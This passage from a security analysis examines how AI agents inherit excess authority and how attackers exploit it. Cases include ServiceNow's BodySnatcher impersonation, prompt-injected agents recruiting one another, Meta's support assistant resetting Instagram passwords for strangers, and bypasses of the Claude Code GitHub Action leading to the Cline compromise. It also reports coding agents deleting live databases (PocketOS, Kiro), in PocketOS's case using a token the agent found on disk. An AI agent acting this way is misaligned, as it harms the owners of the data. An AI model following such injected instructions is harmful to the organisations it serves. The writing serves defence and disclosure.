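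That is right about what the role allowed, but it doesn't account for how likely each user of the role was to delete a live system. Companies often give engineers more access than a job needs because they expect an engineer to hesitate before doing something drastic, but an agent that inherits the access may not hesitate. However, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools.

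The press account suggests that a narrower role might not be enough. Some engineers need permission to delete and rebuild live systems, and an agent working in such an engineer's session gets that permission too. The company then needs a check on the action itself, such as a second person's approval.

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This suggests that Amazon thought correcting one role was insufficient, but it doesn't prove the newspaper right, since peer review also catches human mistakes. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify whether the rule covers an agent's access. It also matters whether the reviewer approves access or specific actions, because a colleague who approves an engineer's access has not seen the deletion that an agent proposes hours later.

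### Sharing an agent that has its maker's login

When an engineer runs an agent in their own session, the agent at least uses the login of the person instructing it. If the engineer shares the agent with colleagues and it keeps using that login, the instructions may come from someone else.

Suppose Carol, the payroll manager, builds an agent to answer her own questions and connects it to the payroll database with her own credentials. She later shares it with the whole company. When Alice asks it for Bob's salary, the agent queries the database as Carol, who may read every record. Alice has gained Carol's access without stealing a password or writing an injection, and the database logs the request under Carol's name.

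The permissions were reasonable when Carol was the only user, and no later step prompted anyone to review them. Rather than use Carol's login, the agent should connect as whoever is asking, or use its own account with access that suits every user. The agent may also stop working when Carol leaves the company and someone closes her account.

### PocketOS and the token on the disk

In the Kiro case, someone had chosen to give the agent its permissions. A few months later, a coding agent used a token it had found itself.

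PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments, and it kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the company's coding agent deleted the volume that stored the live database on 24 April 2026, while working on a task in a staging environment (a test version of the system). In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, identified the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of the backups.

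Railway confirmed the deletion and its cause. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume. He also corrects the early reports on one point. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered all the data.

Railway offers four kinds of access:

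- An account token covers everything in the user's account, across all workspaces.
- A workspace token covers one team's workspace.
- A project token covers one project and can cover a single environment within it, such as staging.
- OAuth access covers whatever a user has agreed to let an outside app do.

The token on the disk was an account token, whereas a project token for the staging environment could not have accessed the live database. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the difference between the two types obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

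Railway's service could not distinguish the agent from a deployment script, since both would send the same request with the same token. When only scripts used such tokens, a person had usually decided in advance what each script would delete. In Abdelwahab's account, the agent chose deletion itself, as a step toward fixing an unrelated problem.

Defences against hostile text would not have helped, because Railway's account of the incident involves none. Nobody had asked for the volume to be deleted, but the token's owner had permission to delete it, so Siu and colleagues' condition doesn't apply either.

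The agent could find the token because coding agents often run under an engineer's login and can read the files that the engineer can read. Call the permissions that someone deliberately gave the agent P(given), and the credentials it can find c₁ to cₙ. Its real permissions are then

P(real) = P(given) ∪ P(c₁) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ)

Each extra credential an agent inherits can only add to what its requests are allowed to do, so a company that reviews only the permissions it gave the agent misses the ones that come with those credentials. The Android defence in the previous section had the opposite effect because it took the intersection of the apps' permissions, so each extra app in the chain could only reduce what a request was allowed to do.

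Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about data lost on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the 48-hour period now covers both.

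Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage, and the agent gets a short-lived token that is never stored on disk. Because the server offers a fixed set of tools, he says "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That seems too strong, since an agent with access to a live project could still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource, and an old account token left on the same machine would still work.

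### Choosing a remedy

The four sources of inherited authority call for different remedies, mainly because different people are in a position to narrow the access.

| Source of authority | Example | Who can narrow it | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform default | Vertex AI service agent | The platform, or a customer who replaces the default | A separate identity for each agent, with few starting permissions |
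| Operator's key | Supabase's service_role | The developer who connects the agent | A role that the row-level rules apply to, or a test copy of the data |
| Engineer's session | Kiro | The engineer's employer | A narrower role for the agent, and approval of destructive actions |
| Found token | PocketOS | Whoever creates or stores the token | Narrow, short-lived tokens kept where the agent cannot read them |

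A fix for one source of inherited credentials may not help with another. Even if PocketOS had created a limited account for its agent, the agent could still have picked up the account token. Keeping tokens off the disk doesn't help with a Vertex AI agent, because its code can request a token from the platform whenever it runs. Tokens that name both the user and the agent would help with shared agents like Carol's, but only if the database checks both names when it decides what to allow.

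Tokens that an agent finds are the hardest to plan for because the company may not know they exist. Keeping an inventory of tokens and replacing them regularly would reduce the number of usable ones. Running the agent in an isolated environment that contains only the files for its task is more dependable, since it also covers tokens the inventory missed. However, an engineer must then supply anything else the agent needs, and under time pressure the quickest way is to give it a token with broad permissions.

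Platforms can also limit the damage from mistakes. A 48-hour undo period works regardless of which credential the agent used or why it deleted something, so it would have helped PocketOS even if nobody had fixed the token. But it works only for deletions. Supabase could not have undone the leak in General Analysis's demonstration, because the customer would already have read the data.

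## Impersonating a user through a trusted assistant: ServiceNow and Instagram

Every agent in the previous section used a genuine credential that gave it too much access. An attacker can also leave the credential alone and impersonate a user, for example by giving the payroll agent Alice's employee number. In 2025, a security researcher found that ServiceNow's business software was vulnerable to this kind of impersonation, and in spring 2026 attackers used a similar weakness to take over Instagram accounts.

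### Two identities behind one chat message

Large organisations use ServiceNow to run internal support. Employees report broken laptops or order equipment, and support staff handle the resulting tickets. Each customer has its own installation, called an instance. ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, also takes messages from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can make requests without logging in to ServiceNow.

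Suppose Alice uses Slack to request a new laptop. AppOmni, a company that sells security tools for business software, explains that ServiceNow then has to identify both the integration, which is the program that connects Slack to ServiceNow, and Alice, the user it acts for. The integration can authenticate with a fixed secret that works like a password. A feature called auto-linking matches Alice's Slack identity to her ServiceNow account, and the chatbot then acts with her permissions.

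The check on Alice depends on the check on the integration, because ServiceNow doesn't handle her login. It only receives a message from the integration that names Alice as the author. That is decent evidence that she wrote it if Slack has verified her login and only the integration has the secret. Her email address can then identify her account, even though everyone she writes to knows it, because the secret shows that the message came from the integration.

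### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow later let outside programs reach AI agents through the chatbot and added integration settings for this purpose. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, found that these settings undermined both checks. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-12420.

The new settings came with the same secret in every customer's instance, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it from one instance could use it on any other where the settings were active. The secret therefore no longer showed that a request came from a particular company's integration.

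The secret alone gave a stranger very little, since the chatbot still treated the sender as an unidentified outsider. But auto-linking accepted an email address from anyone who sent the secret, without requiring a second proof such as a code from the user's phone. The chatbot would therefore have treated a stranger who sent Carol's address as Carol for the rest of the conversation. Even if her employer required multi-factor authentication (a second proof at login) or single sign-on (one company-wide login for every program), neither would have helped, because the stranger never went through a login page.

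ServiceNow said in its advisory that an attacker could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The damage depended on which of those operations the attacker could carry out through the chatbot.

### From impersonation to administrator access

Without an AI agent, the attacker could do very little. Virtual Agent follows "topics", which are workflows that a developer lays out in advance, such as filing a ticket. The worst use AppOmni found for the two failures alone was to send human support staff a message through the chatbot under a trusted name, perhaps asking them to create an account. Replies went to a fixed address that the attacker didn't control, so the attacker couldn't hold a conversation. AppOmni calls the risk at this stage "relatively minimal".

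ServiceNow had also built a separate interface for outside AI agents, and this one required a ServiceNow account. It converted each request into the chatbot's format and added it to the chatbot's queue. Costello found he could skip the account check and start an agent by sending a request in that format straight to the chatbot. The agent only had to be active, and the user had to have permission to run it, but the attacker could choose which user to impersonate. Customers generally believed that an agent also had to be deployed to a suitable chat channel before anyone could run it outside testing.

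ServiceNow supplied its customers with example agents. One of them, the Record Management agent, had a tool that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow keeps user accounts as records in one table and the roles those users hold as records in another, so this tool could create a user and make that user an administrator. Costello's demonstration went as follows:

1. He sent the shared secret and an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow linked the conversation to the administrator's account.
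2. He asked the Record Management agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role.
3. The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record, and Costello confirmed.
4. He set a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

The agent's requests for confirmation went to the fixed reply address, so Costello never saw them. He knew they were coming, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval. A confirmation step lets a user catch an agent's mistakes, but it relies on the same identity check as the original request. If ServiceNow has mistaken the attacker for the administrator, it also accepts the attacker's approval as the administrator's.

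Costello also needed the new user's internal ID, which a role record has to contain, but he couldn't see it because he received no replies. He requested both the user record and the role record in one message, and the agent copied the ID from the first into the second.

Requiring single sign-on for the new account would not have contained the attack for long. AppOmni points out that an attacker could tell the agent to turn on direct login, or could skip the account and have the agent create a way to access the data without a login.

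### What ServiceNow fixed and what it left to customers

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts and notified its customers. The public catalogue entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, appeared on 12 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and AppOmni published the technical details the same week. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers who run the software on their own machines time to update.

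CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" for exploitation in MITRE's record, *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform*, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be "total". The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because the chatbot handled an impersonator's requests under the real user's identity, so past abuse might be hard to recognize.

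ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent, which closed the route Costello had used. But AppOmni calls these changes "point-in-time fixes", because a customer can recreate the same combination by connecting its own chatbot with email-only linking and building its own powerful agent. The Stack quotes Costello's warning that in that case "the vendor is not going to help you".

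AppOmni recommends that customers require multi-factor authentication when a user links an outside identity to a ServiceNow account. The linking script must also carry out the check, so changing a setting is not enough. AppOmni also advises reviewing new agents before deployment and switching off unused ones, which ServiceNow's dashboard flags after 90 days without use.

Requiring extra proof at linking seems the most valuable of these measures because it would have stopped the impersonation itself. Reviewing agents only limits what an impersonator can do. Giving each customer a different secret would also help, but if linking still required only an email address, someone who stole one company's secret could pose as anyone in that company.

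### Agents that recruit one another

AppOmni had already published a different attack on ServiceNow's agents, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in November. In that attack, ServiceNow identified every user correctly.

The attack uses agent discovery, which lets an agent find another agent to do a task it can't do itself. AppOmni traces the risk to three defaults: the available language models support discovery, ServiceNow puts agents deployed to the same chatbot into one team, and publishing an agent makes it discoverable. Customers often don't realise that their agents share a team.

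Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorized support tickets. The other was the Record Management agent, which in this test could read and change tickets. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with a prompt injection in its description.

When the administrator asked for the ticket to be categorized, the first agent followed the injected text and recruited the second. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out.

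By default, these agents have the permissions of whoever started the conversation. That rule would stop Alice from accessing Bob's record, but here an administrator started the conversation, so the agents had an administrator's access while following text written by an ordinary user. The ordinary user never pretended to be anyone else, so multi-factor authentication and a better secret would have made no difference. The case resembles Carol's hostile email, except that a colleague wrote the text and the first agent needed a second agent's tools.

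ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Costello found the behavior alarming because it was the expected result of the default settings and, in his words, "isn't a bug in the AI".

His main advice is to require the user's approval before powerful tools run. This should work better here than it did against BodySnatcher, because the request goes to the real administrator, who may well question why categorizing one ticket involves copying another. He also suggests dividing agents into small teams, each with only the tools for one kind of task. A malicious ticket could still mislead an agent, but that agent would have fewer tools to misuse.

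A stricter rule would limit the agents to actions that both the administrator and the ticket's author may take, as the Android defence did with apps. It would have protected the restricted ticket, which the author had no right to read. But support staff read tickets from everyone in the company, and their agents could do very little after opening one from a new employee with few permissions.

### The Instagram account takeovers

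BodySnatcher was a researcher's demonstration, but on Instagram, attackers found the weakness first and used it for weeks before Meta, Instagram's owner, discovered the attacks.

Identity is hard to check during account recovery because the person asking has lost the usual proof, the password. Services normally rely instead on something the owner linked to the account earlier, such as an email address or phone number. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the wide release of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could carry out some requests itself, including password resets. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

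404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported at the start of June that hackers claimed to have used the assistant to break into prominent Instagram accounts. Someone had recently taken over the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force. The hackers said they had also taken short account names, which sell for large sums.

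Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, which pro-Iranian hackers had posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, then asked the assistant to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to a press report quoted in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the attacker gave the code to the assistant, which displayed a button for resetting the password.

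Returning the code proves only that someone can read mail at the address. This is good evidence that they own the account if the address was already linked to it, but no evidence if they have just supplied the address. The apparent location was weak evidence for a related reason. Checking it might catch a careless thief, but attackers who know that a service considers location can pass the test about as reliably as the owner can.

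### What Meta confirmed

In a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta said the recovery tool "functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate part of the code stopped the system from checking whether the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent password reset links to unknown addresses that it should have refused.

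This agrees with the press accounts on the essential point, which is that a stranger could supply the address. The details differ:

| Point | Meta's letter | Attackers and reporters |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker asked for | A password reset link, sent to an address not on the account | A new email address on the account |
| What arrived at the address | The reset link | A one-time code |
| Disguised location | Not mentioned | Part of the method in the video |
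| Where the fault lay | A missing check outside the AI tool | An assistant that did what it was told |

Early reports also disagreed about whether the attack bypassed two-factor authentication, Instagram's second proof at login. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said it did so entirely. Meta says that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and the hackers behind the video said the same. A correction in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) helps explain the confusion, since attackers did use password resets to target accounts that had two-factor authentication.

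The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later.

Press accounts give the total as both "at least" and "up to" 20,225. "Up to" fits Meta's counting method better. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counts users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. It calls the resulting count of 37 Nebraskans an "upper bound" because some may have been recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek reports that the same caveat applies to the total.

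The Maine listing doesn't specify whether the total of 20,225 affected users is worldwide, but the state figures suggest that it includes users outside the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the country's population and had 67 affected users, which would imply roughly 6,700 nationwide if the attackers' targets were spread evenly. They probably weren't, since the attackers wanted famous accounts and short names, but the total is about three times that estimate.

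Meta says that on 31 May it disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links it had sent. It then made everyone who might be affected prove their identity before using their account again. It promised to add the missing address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* notes reports of further takeovers after Meta announced a fix.

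### What the agents added

Some security writers see little in these cases that is specific to AI. Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) attributes BodySnatcher to neglected security basics. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026), Willison writes that the Instagram attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection and faults Meta for letting a support bot hand over an account in one go. Schneier disagrees. He expects attackers to find many other ways to persuade chatbots and concludes that chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application".

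One way to test these views is to ask whether the attack would still work if an ordinary web form with access to the same functions replaced the language model.

On Instagram, a web form that sent a reset link to any address a visitor typed in would have lost the same accounts. The attacker in the video made a plain request and didn't need to trick the model. An ordinary check would fix the flaw. The function that sends the link should compare the address with the one on file and refuse if they differ, regardless of the model's output. A stranger who persuaded the assistant could then at most trigger an email to the account's real owner.

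Schneier's argument is stronger for people who have also lost access to their old email address, because somebody has to judge whether they own the account. If a language model makes that judgment, persuasion becomes a real danger. Attackers also talk human agents into handing over accounts, as the threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security, so The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* is too generous when it argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Still, a support team might have noticed so many strangers asking to change an address, since Meta's total works out at up to 460 accounts a day. The assistant also made recovery faster. Meta says it typically responds in under five seconds, whereas recovering an Instagram account could previously take weeks.

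The agent mattered more in BodySnatcher. A web form that let a visitor create any record after typing in an administrator's email address would be just as dangerous, but a developer would be unlikely to build one. The older chatbot was fairly safe despite the bad identity check because a developer had chosen each action it could take. Developers give agents general tools so that the agents can handle requests nobody planned for, and here a general tool let an attacker use a minor flaw to take full control of a company's instance. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" in the public catalogue.

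Still, the model's judgment was not the main problem in BodySnatcher. The model received a routine administrative request from someone ServiceNow had identified as an administrator, and it asked for confirmation twice. A more cautious model might have refused to create a new administrator through a chat window, but it would also have refused real administrators.

The recruitment attack requires a model that may take the ticket's description as an instruction and can then find another agent to carry it out. Conventional software that sorts tickets by keyword treats the description as data, so a hostile ticket would at worst end up in the wrong category. AppOmni's remedies therefore restrict what the agents can do after they read the ticket and do not change the login system.

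## Trusted bot accounts in software pipelines: the Claude Code GitHub Action

In AppOmni's test, the hostile ticket came from someone inside the company. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and work on code, anyone can open an account and file a similar ticket, and many projects now have an AI agent that reads these tickets.

A project keeps its code in a repository. An outsider can open an issue to report a problem, or a pull request to propose a change. The pull request usually comes from a fork, which is the outsider's own copy of the repository. A maintainer with write access then decides whether to merge the change.

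Projects automate much of this work. Microsoft (2026) describes a GitHub workflow as a file that lists jobs to run when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening a pull request. The jobs run on a machine, usually temporary, called a runner. Depending on the settings, the runner may hold a token for the repository, keys for cloud services and tokens for publishing software. If a stranger's issue can start a workflow, the stranger has some influence over a machine that may hold those credentials.

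Many workflows therefore check the actor field, which contains the name of the account that started them. That account may belong to a person or to a GitHub App, a program that works on GitHub under its own name. *GitHub Actions exploitation* (Vincent, 2024) calls Apps "a nice alternative" to creating a service account. App account names end in "[bot]", so a workflow can easily recognize them.

### Merging changes because the actor was Dependabot

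Dependabot is a GitHub App that opens a pull request when one of a project's libraries has a new version. Approving every update by hand is tedious, so many teams wrote workflows that automatically merged a pull request if the actor was Dependabot. They assumed that Dependabot had also written the change.

But the actor is whoever caused the latest event, as BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* explains, and that may not be whoever opened the pull request. Vincent found that a stranger could exploit the difference:

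1. The attacker forks the project, adds a malicious file and lets Dependabot update a library in the fork. Dependabot creates a branch (a separate line of changes) that contains both the update and the malicious file.
2. The attacker opens a pull request from that branch to the real project. The actor is the attacker, so the workflow doesn't merge it.
3. Back in the fork, the attacker tells Dependabot to rebuild its branch. This also updates the pull request in the real project, and the actor is now Dependabot.
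4. The workflow merges the malicious file.

Vincent demonstrated this on a copy of Spring Security, a Java library for logins and permissions, and found the same weak check in another project, tRPC. Both projects fixed it. According to BoostSecurity, attackers used the pattern in December 2024 against the Kong Ingress Controller, a program that directs network traffic.

Although BoostSecurity calls Dependabot a confused deputy, the workflow had the authority to merge, and Dependabot contributed only its name. An attacker could therefore misuse a bot with no special access to the project, as long as a workflow there trusted the bot's name.

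It is better to check the pull request's author, which doesn't change when someone else updates the pull request. Vincent knew of no way for an attacker to make Dependabot open a pull request in a repository the attacker didn't control. Homebrew, a project that distributes software for Macs, already checked the author in its workflow, and GitHub's own example Dependabot workflows now do the same.

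The author field still doesn't show who wrote each change in a pull request. BoostSecurity points out that someone with write access can add changes to Dependabot's branch after Dependabot has opened the pull request. *CVE-2022-29220*, an entry in NVD, the US database of software flaws, described a similar problem two years before Vincent's article. A popular tool for merging Dependabot's updates checked only the actor and didn't verify Dependabot's cryptographic signature. Names on changes are easy to fake, so another program in the pipeline could have added a change under Dependabot's name.

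### The "[bot]" exemption

Anthropic made a similar assumption about bots in its Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, inside a workflow. Projects use it to review pull requests, sort issues and write code. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that referred to the action.

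The action normally works through Anthropic's GitHub App, which by default can read and change a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Because a hostile issue could misdirect an agent with that much access, Anthropic let only people with write access start the action. RyotaK (2026) found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the check exempted Apps. The action accepted any actor whose name ended in "[bot]" without looking up its permissions.

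Anyone can register an App and install it on their own repository. That App can then open an issue or pull request in any public repository, much as any user can, even if nobody has installed it there. A stranger whose own account would fail the check could therefore pass it by using an App. RyotaK grants that trusting bot accounts seems reasonable at first, since administrators usually choose which Apps to install. GitHub reported the actor correctly, but "[bot]" showed only the account type, and it was almost worthless as a trust signal because any attacker could get it.

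The exemption mattered only in agent mode, where Claude carries out a prepared prompt automatically, for instance whenever a new issue arrives. In the action's other mode, tag mode, Claude responds when someone mentions it, and a further check, missing from agent mode, required the actor to have a user-type account.

### Exchanging the workflow's identity for write access

To gain access to anything, the attacker had to start the agent and also get Claude to follow a prompt injection in the issue. RyotaK used one that made Claude read the runner's environment variables, which are settings that often include credentials, and copy them into the issue, where the attacker could read them.

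Some of those credentials let the workflow prove its identity to outside services. The action used them in three steps:

1. It asked GitHub for a signed token that identified the workflow and its repository.
2. It sent the signed token to Anthropic's server.
3. The server verified the token and returned another one, which gave Anthropic's App write access to the repository.

An attacker with the credentials for the first step could carry out the whole exchange from another computer, because the signed token would identify the workflow and its repository but not the program that requested it.

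A similar agent-mode workflow ran in the repository that holds the action's own code. An attacker could therefore have changed the action itself, and the change would have reached every project that used it.

RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. The article came out on 1 June, after several more rounds of fixes for related problems. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

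The fix extends tag mode's additional check to agent mode. The action looks up the actor's account type on GitHub and, by default, refuses any type other than "User". The account type shows only how someone registered the account, not whether a human is using it, although the function's name suggests that it detects humans. A script can use a person's token, and the coding agents in the Kiro and PocketOS incidents used people's credentials.

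The fix still stops this attack because the stranger now has to use an ordinary account, which needs write access. However, projects can't use legitimate bots to start the action unless they change the default. A more precise check would test whether the particular App has write permission in the particular repository.

Anthropic also removed credentials from the environment of the programs that Claude starts. Microsoft later found that Claude's file-reading tool ran inside the main process, which still held the credentials, so a hostile issue could make the tool read the Anthropic API key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on 5 May.

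### Editing an issue after its author has passed the check

RyotaK also found a way to use a trusted person's issue. It began with a setting that lets people without write access start the action. Anthropic called the setting risky in its documentation and recommended it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as permission to change issues. But Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start it, and many projects copied the example.

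Permission to change issues was enough for an attack. A stranger could open a hostile issue and get Claude to reveal the sorting workflow's token in a public summary of its work. The stranger would then wait for a maintainer to open an issue that mentioned Claude, which would start a second workflow with access to the more powerful token from Anthropic's server. The stranger could use the stolen token to rewrite the maintainer's issue before Claude read it.

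The maintainer would pass the permission check because the maintainer had opened the issue. Claude would then read the stranger's text as part of a trusted request. The action checked who had opened the issue but fetched the text later, when someone else might have changed it.

To address this, Anthropic made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow was triggered, and turned off the public summary by default. Separately, version 1.0.37 of the action added the ability to filter comments by author, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.37*.

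RyotaK advises against opening the action to everyone, even when its permissions seem harmless. This advice deserves serious consideration because, by June, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

### Taking the cut-off time from someone else's event

Ignoring later edits works only if the action correctly identifies when the authorized request arrived. In August 2026, the security company CodeAnt AI reported that the action could get that time wrong. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes the flaw in version 1.0.185.

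The attacker in this case is a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, which lets them comment on issues and manage their labels but not change code. The project has set up the action to start when a maintainer labels an issue "claude". The collaborator can apply the label too, but the action does not start because they lack write access.

The test followed this timeline:

- **09:59** The issue already contains a task written by the maintainer.
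- **10:01** The maintainer applies the label, and the action accepts the maintainer's permission.
- **10:02** The collaborator posts a comment containing a value for a release approval.
- **10:03** The collaborator removes the label and applies it again.

The action should have excluded the comment, which did not exist at 10:01. But it took the cut-off time from the newest event with the same label in the issue's history, rather than from the event that had started it. The newest event was the collaborator's, at 10:03. The comment was older than that, so the action included it in Claude's prompt.

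It is as if Carol approved a list of salary changes at 10:01, someone without her authority then edited the file, and that edit triggered the payroll system to process the whole list at 10:03. Carol's approval was genuine, but the system applied it to a version of the list she had never seen.

CodeAnt varied one condition at a time to confirm the cause:

| What the collaborator does | May the run start? | Cut-off | Is the comment included? | Result |
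|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to start the action directly | No | None | No | Nothing written |
| Doesn't touch the labels after 10:01 | Yes, for the maintainer | 10:01 | No | No file with the collaborator's value |
| Applies a different label | Yes, for the maintainer | 10:01 | No | No file with the collaborator's value |
| Reapplies the same label | Yes, for the maintainer | 10:03 | Yes | The value goes into a file in the repository |
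| Reapplies the same label, but the software requires a matching actor | Yes, for the maintainer | 10:01 | No | No file with the collaborator's value |

The different-label run shows that not all later activity moves the cut-off. The matching-actor run shows that comparing the two accounts would have stopped this attack. CodeAnt repeated the tests three times with the same results.

The maintainer's task was to copy the latest approval value into a file, and the collaborator's comment supplied the value. The comment contained no instructions to Claude, so a prompt injection detector would probably have found nothing wrong. CodeAnt used a local stand-in for the model, so the test shows that the software would carry the value into the repository, but it doesn't measure how a live model would behave. There is little reason to expect a live model to refuse, since copying the value was the assigned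 task.

An attack would need a workflow that starts from a label, a collaborator willing to abuse the triage role, a task that depends on comments, and good timing. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, a high severity. CodeAnt reported it on 5 August, and no fixed version had been confirmed by 24 August. No public notice of a fix appears to have followed. CodeAnt's second account of the flaw, Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, lists a code change concerning trigger times among its references but doesn't describe it as a fix.

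Jha recommends carrying the identity of the original event through the whole run. Comparing actors is a weaker remedy, because if the maintainer reapplied the label at 10:05, the actors would match and the first run could still pick the later time. In the meantime, projects can restrict who may apply the label and have someone review what the action writes.

### The Cline compromise

CodeAnt and RyotaK found these flaws through research, but RyotaK notes that attackers had already exploited related misconfigurations. The best-documented case involves Cline, an AI coding tool.

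On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), they let any GitHub user start it and gave Claude a tool for running commands. Cline had switched off the check on the caller, so an attacker didn't have to get past it.

The maintainers had limited the workflow's own token, which could read the code and change issues but could not publish software. However, the workflow shared a cache with the one that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache stores downloaded files for later jobs to reuse. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how an attacker who controlled Claude could replace files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would then run the replacements with its publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish the versions that ordinary users installed.

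The nightly workflow trusted the files because they came from the project's own cache, just as the second payroll agent trusted the corrections because they came from the first.

Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone else had probably stolen them by then. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury traces the attack to a hostile issue opened on 28 January by an account called "glthub-actions". The attacker seems to have copied it from tests in Khan's public practice repository.

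The account's name imitates "github-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i". This might have fooled a maintainer who glanced at the issue, but the workflow would have accepted any name. It was an ordinary user account, so it would apparently also have passed the account-type check Anthropic had added to agent mode twelve days earlier, and only the requirement for write access would have stopped it.

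The evidence connecting that issue to the stolen token is circumstantial because the attacker's files are gone, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the route only as reported. On 17 February, someone used Cline's token for npm, a site where programmers get JavaScript software, to publish an unauthorized version of its command-line tool. This version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The unauthorized version remained the current one for about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads.

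Cline had deleted the wrong token and believed this one was revoked. The npm page for managing the organisation's tokens showed none active because it didn't list the one that still worked. On 10 February, Khan had passed on an anonymous warning that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all, and later admitted that it should have investigated more carefully.

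The official advisory, listed in OSV as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident's severity as low, while Bargury calls it "as high as it gets". The low rating fits the harm done, since OpenClaw wasn't malicious and the attacker didn't alter Cline's own program, but Bargury's better reflects the danger, because the same token could have published anything.

Cline now publishes to npm using the workflow's identity, so it no longer has to store a long-lived token that someone might forget to revoke. This wouldn't stop an attacker whose code runs inside the publishing workflow, because the code could use that identity too. Cline also removed the cache from its publishing workflows, which addresses that danger more directly.

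### Testing attacks on live workflows

Cline's attacker put instructions in an issue, but a pull request can also supply files that an agent treats as its owner's instructions. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes one such flaw in Anthropic's action. When a maintainer asked Claude to review a stranger's pull request, the action loaded a settings file from that pull request, and the file could run the stranger's code on the runner. The maintainer was authorized to start the action. Version 1.0.74 fixed the flaw by loading the relevant settings from the project's existing code instead.

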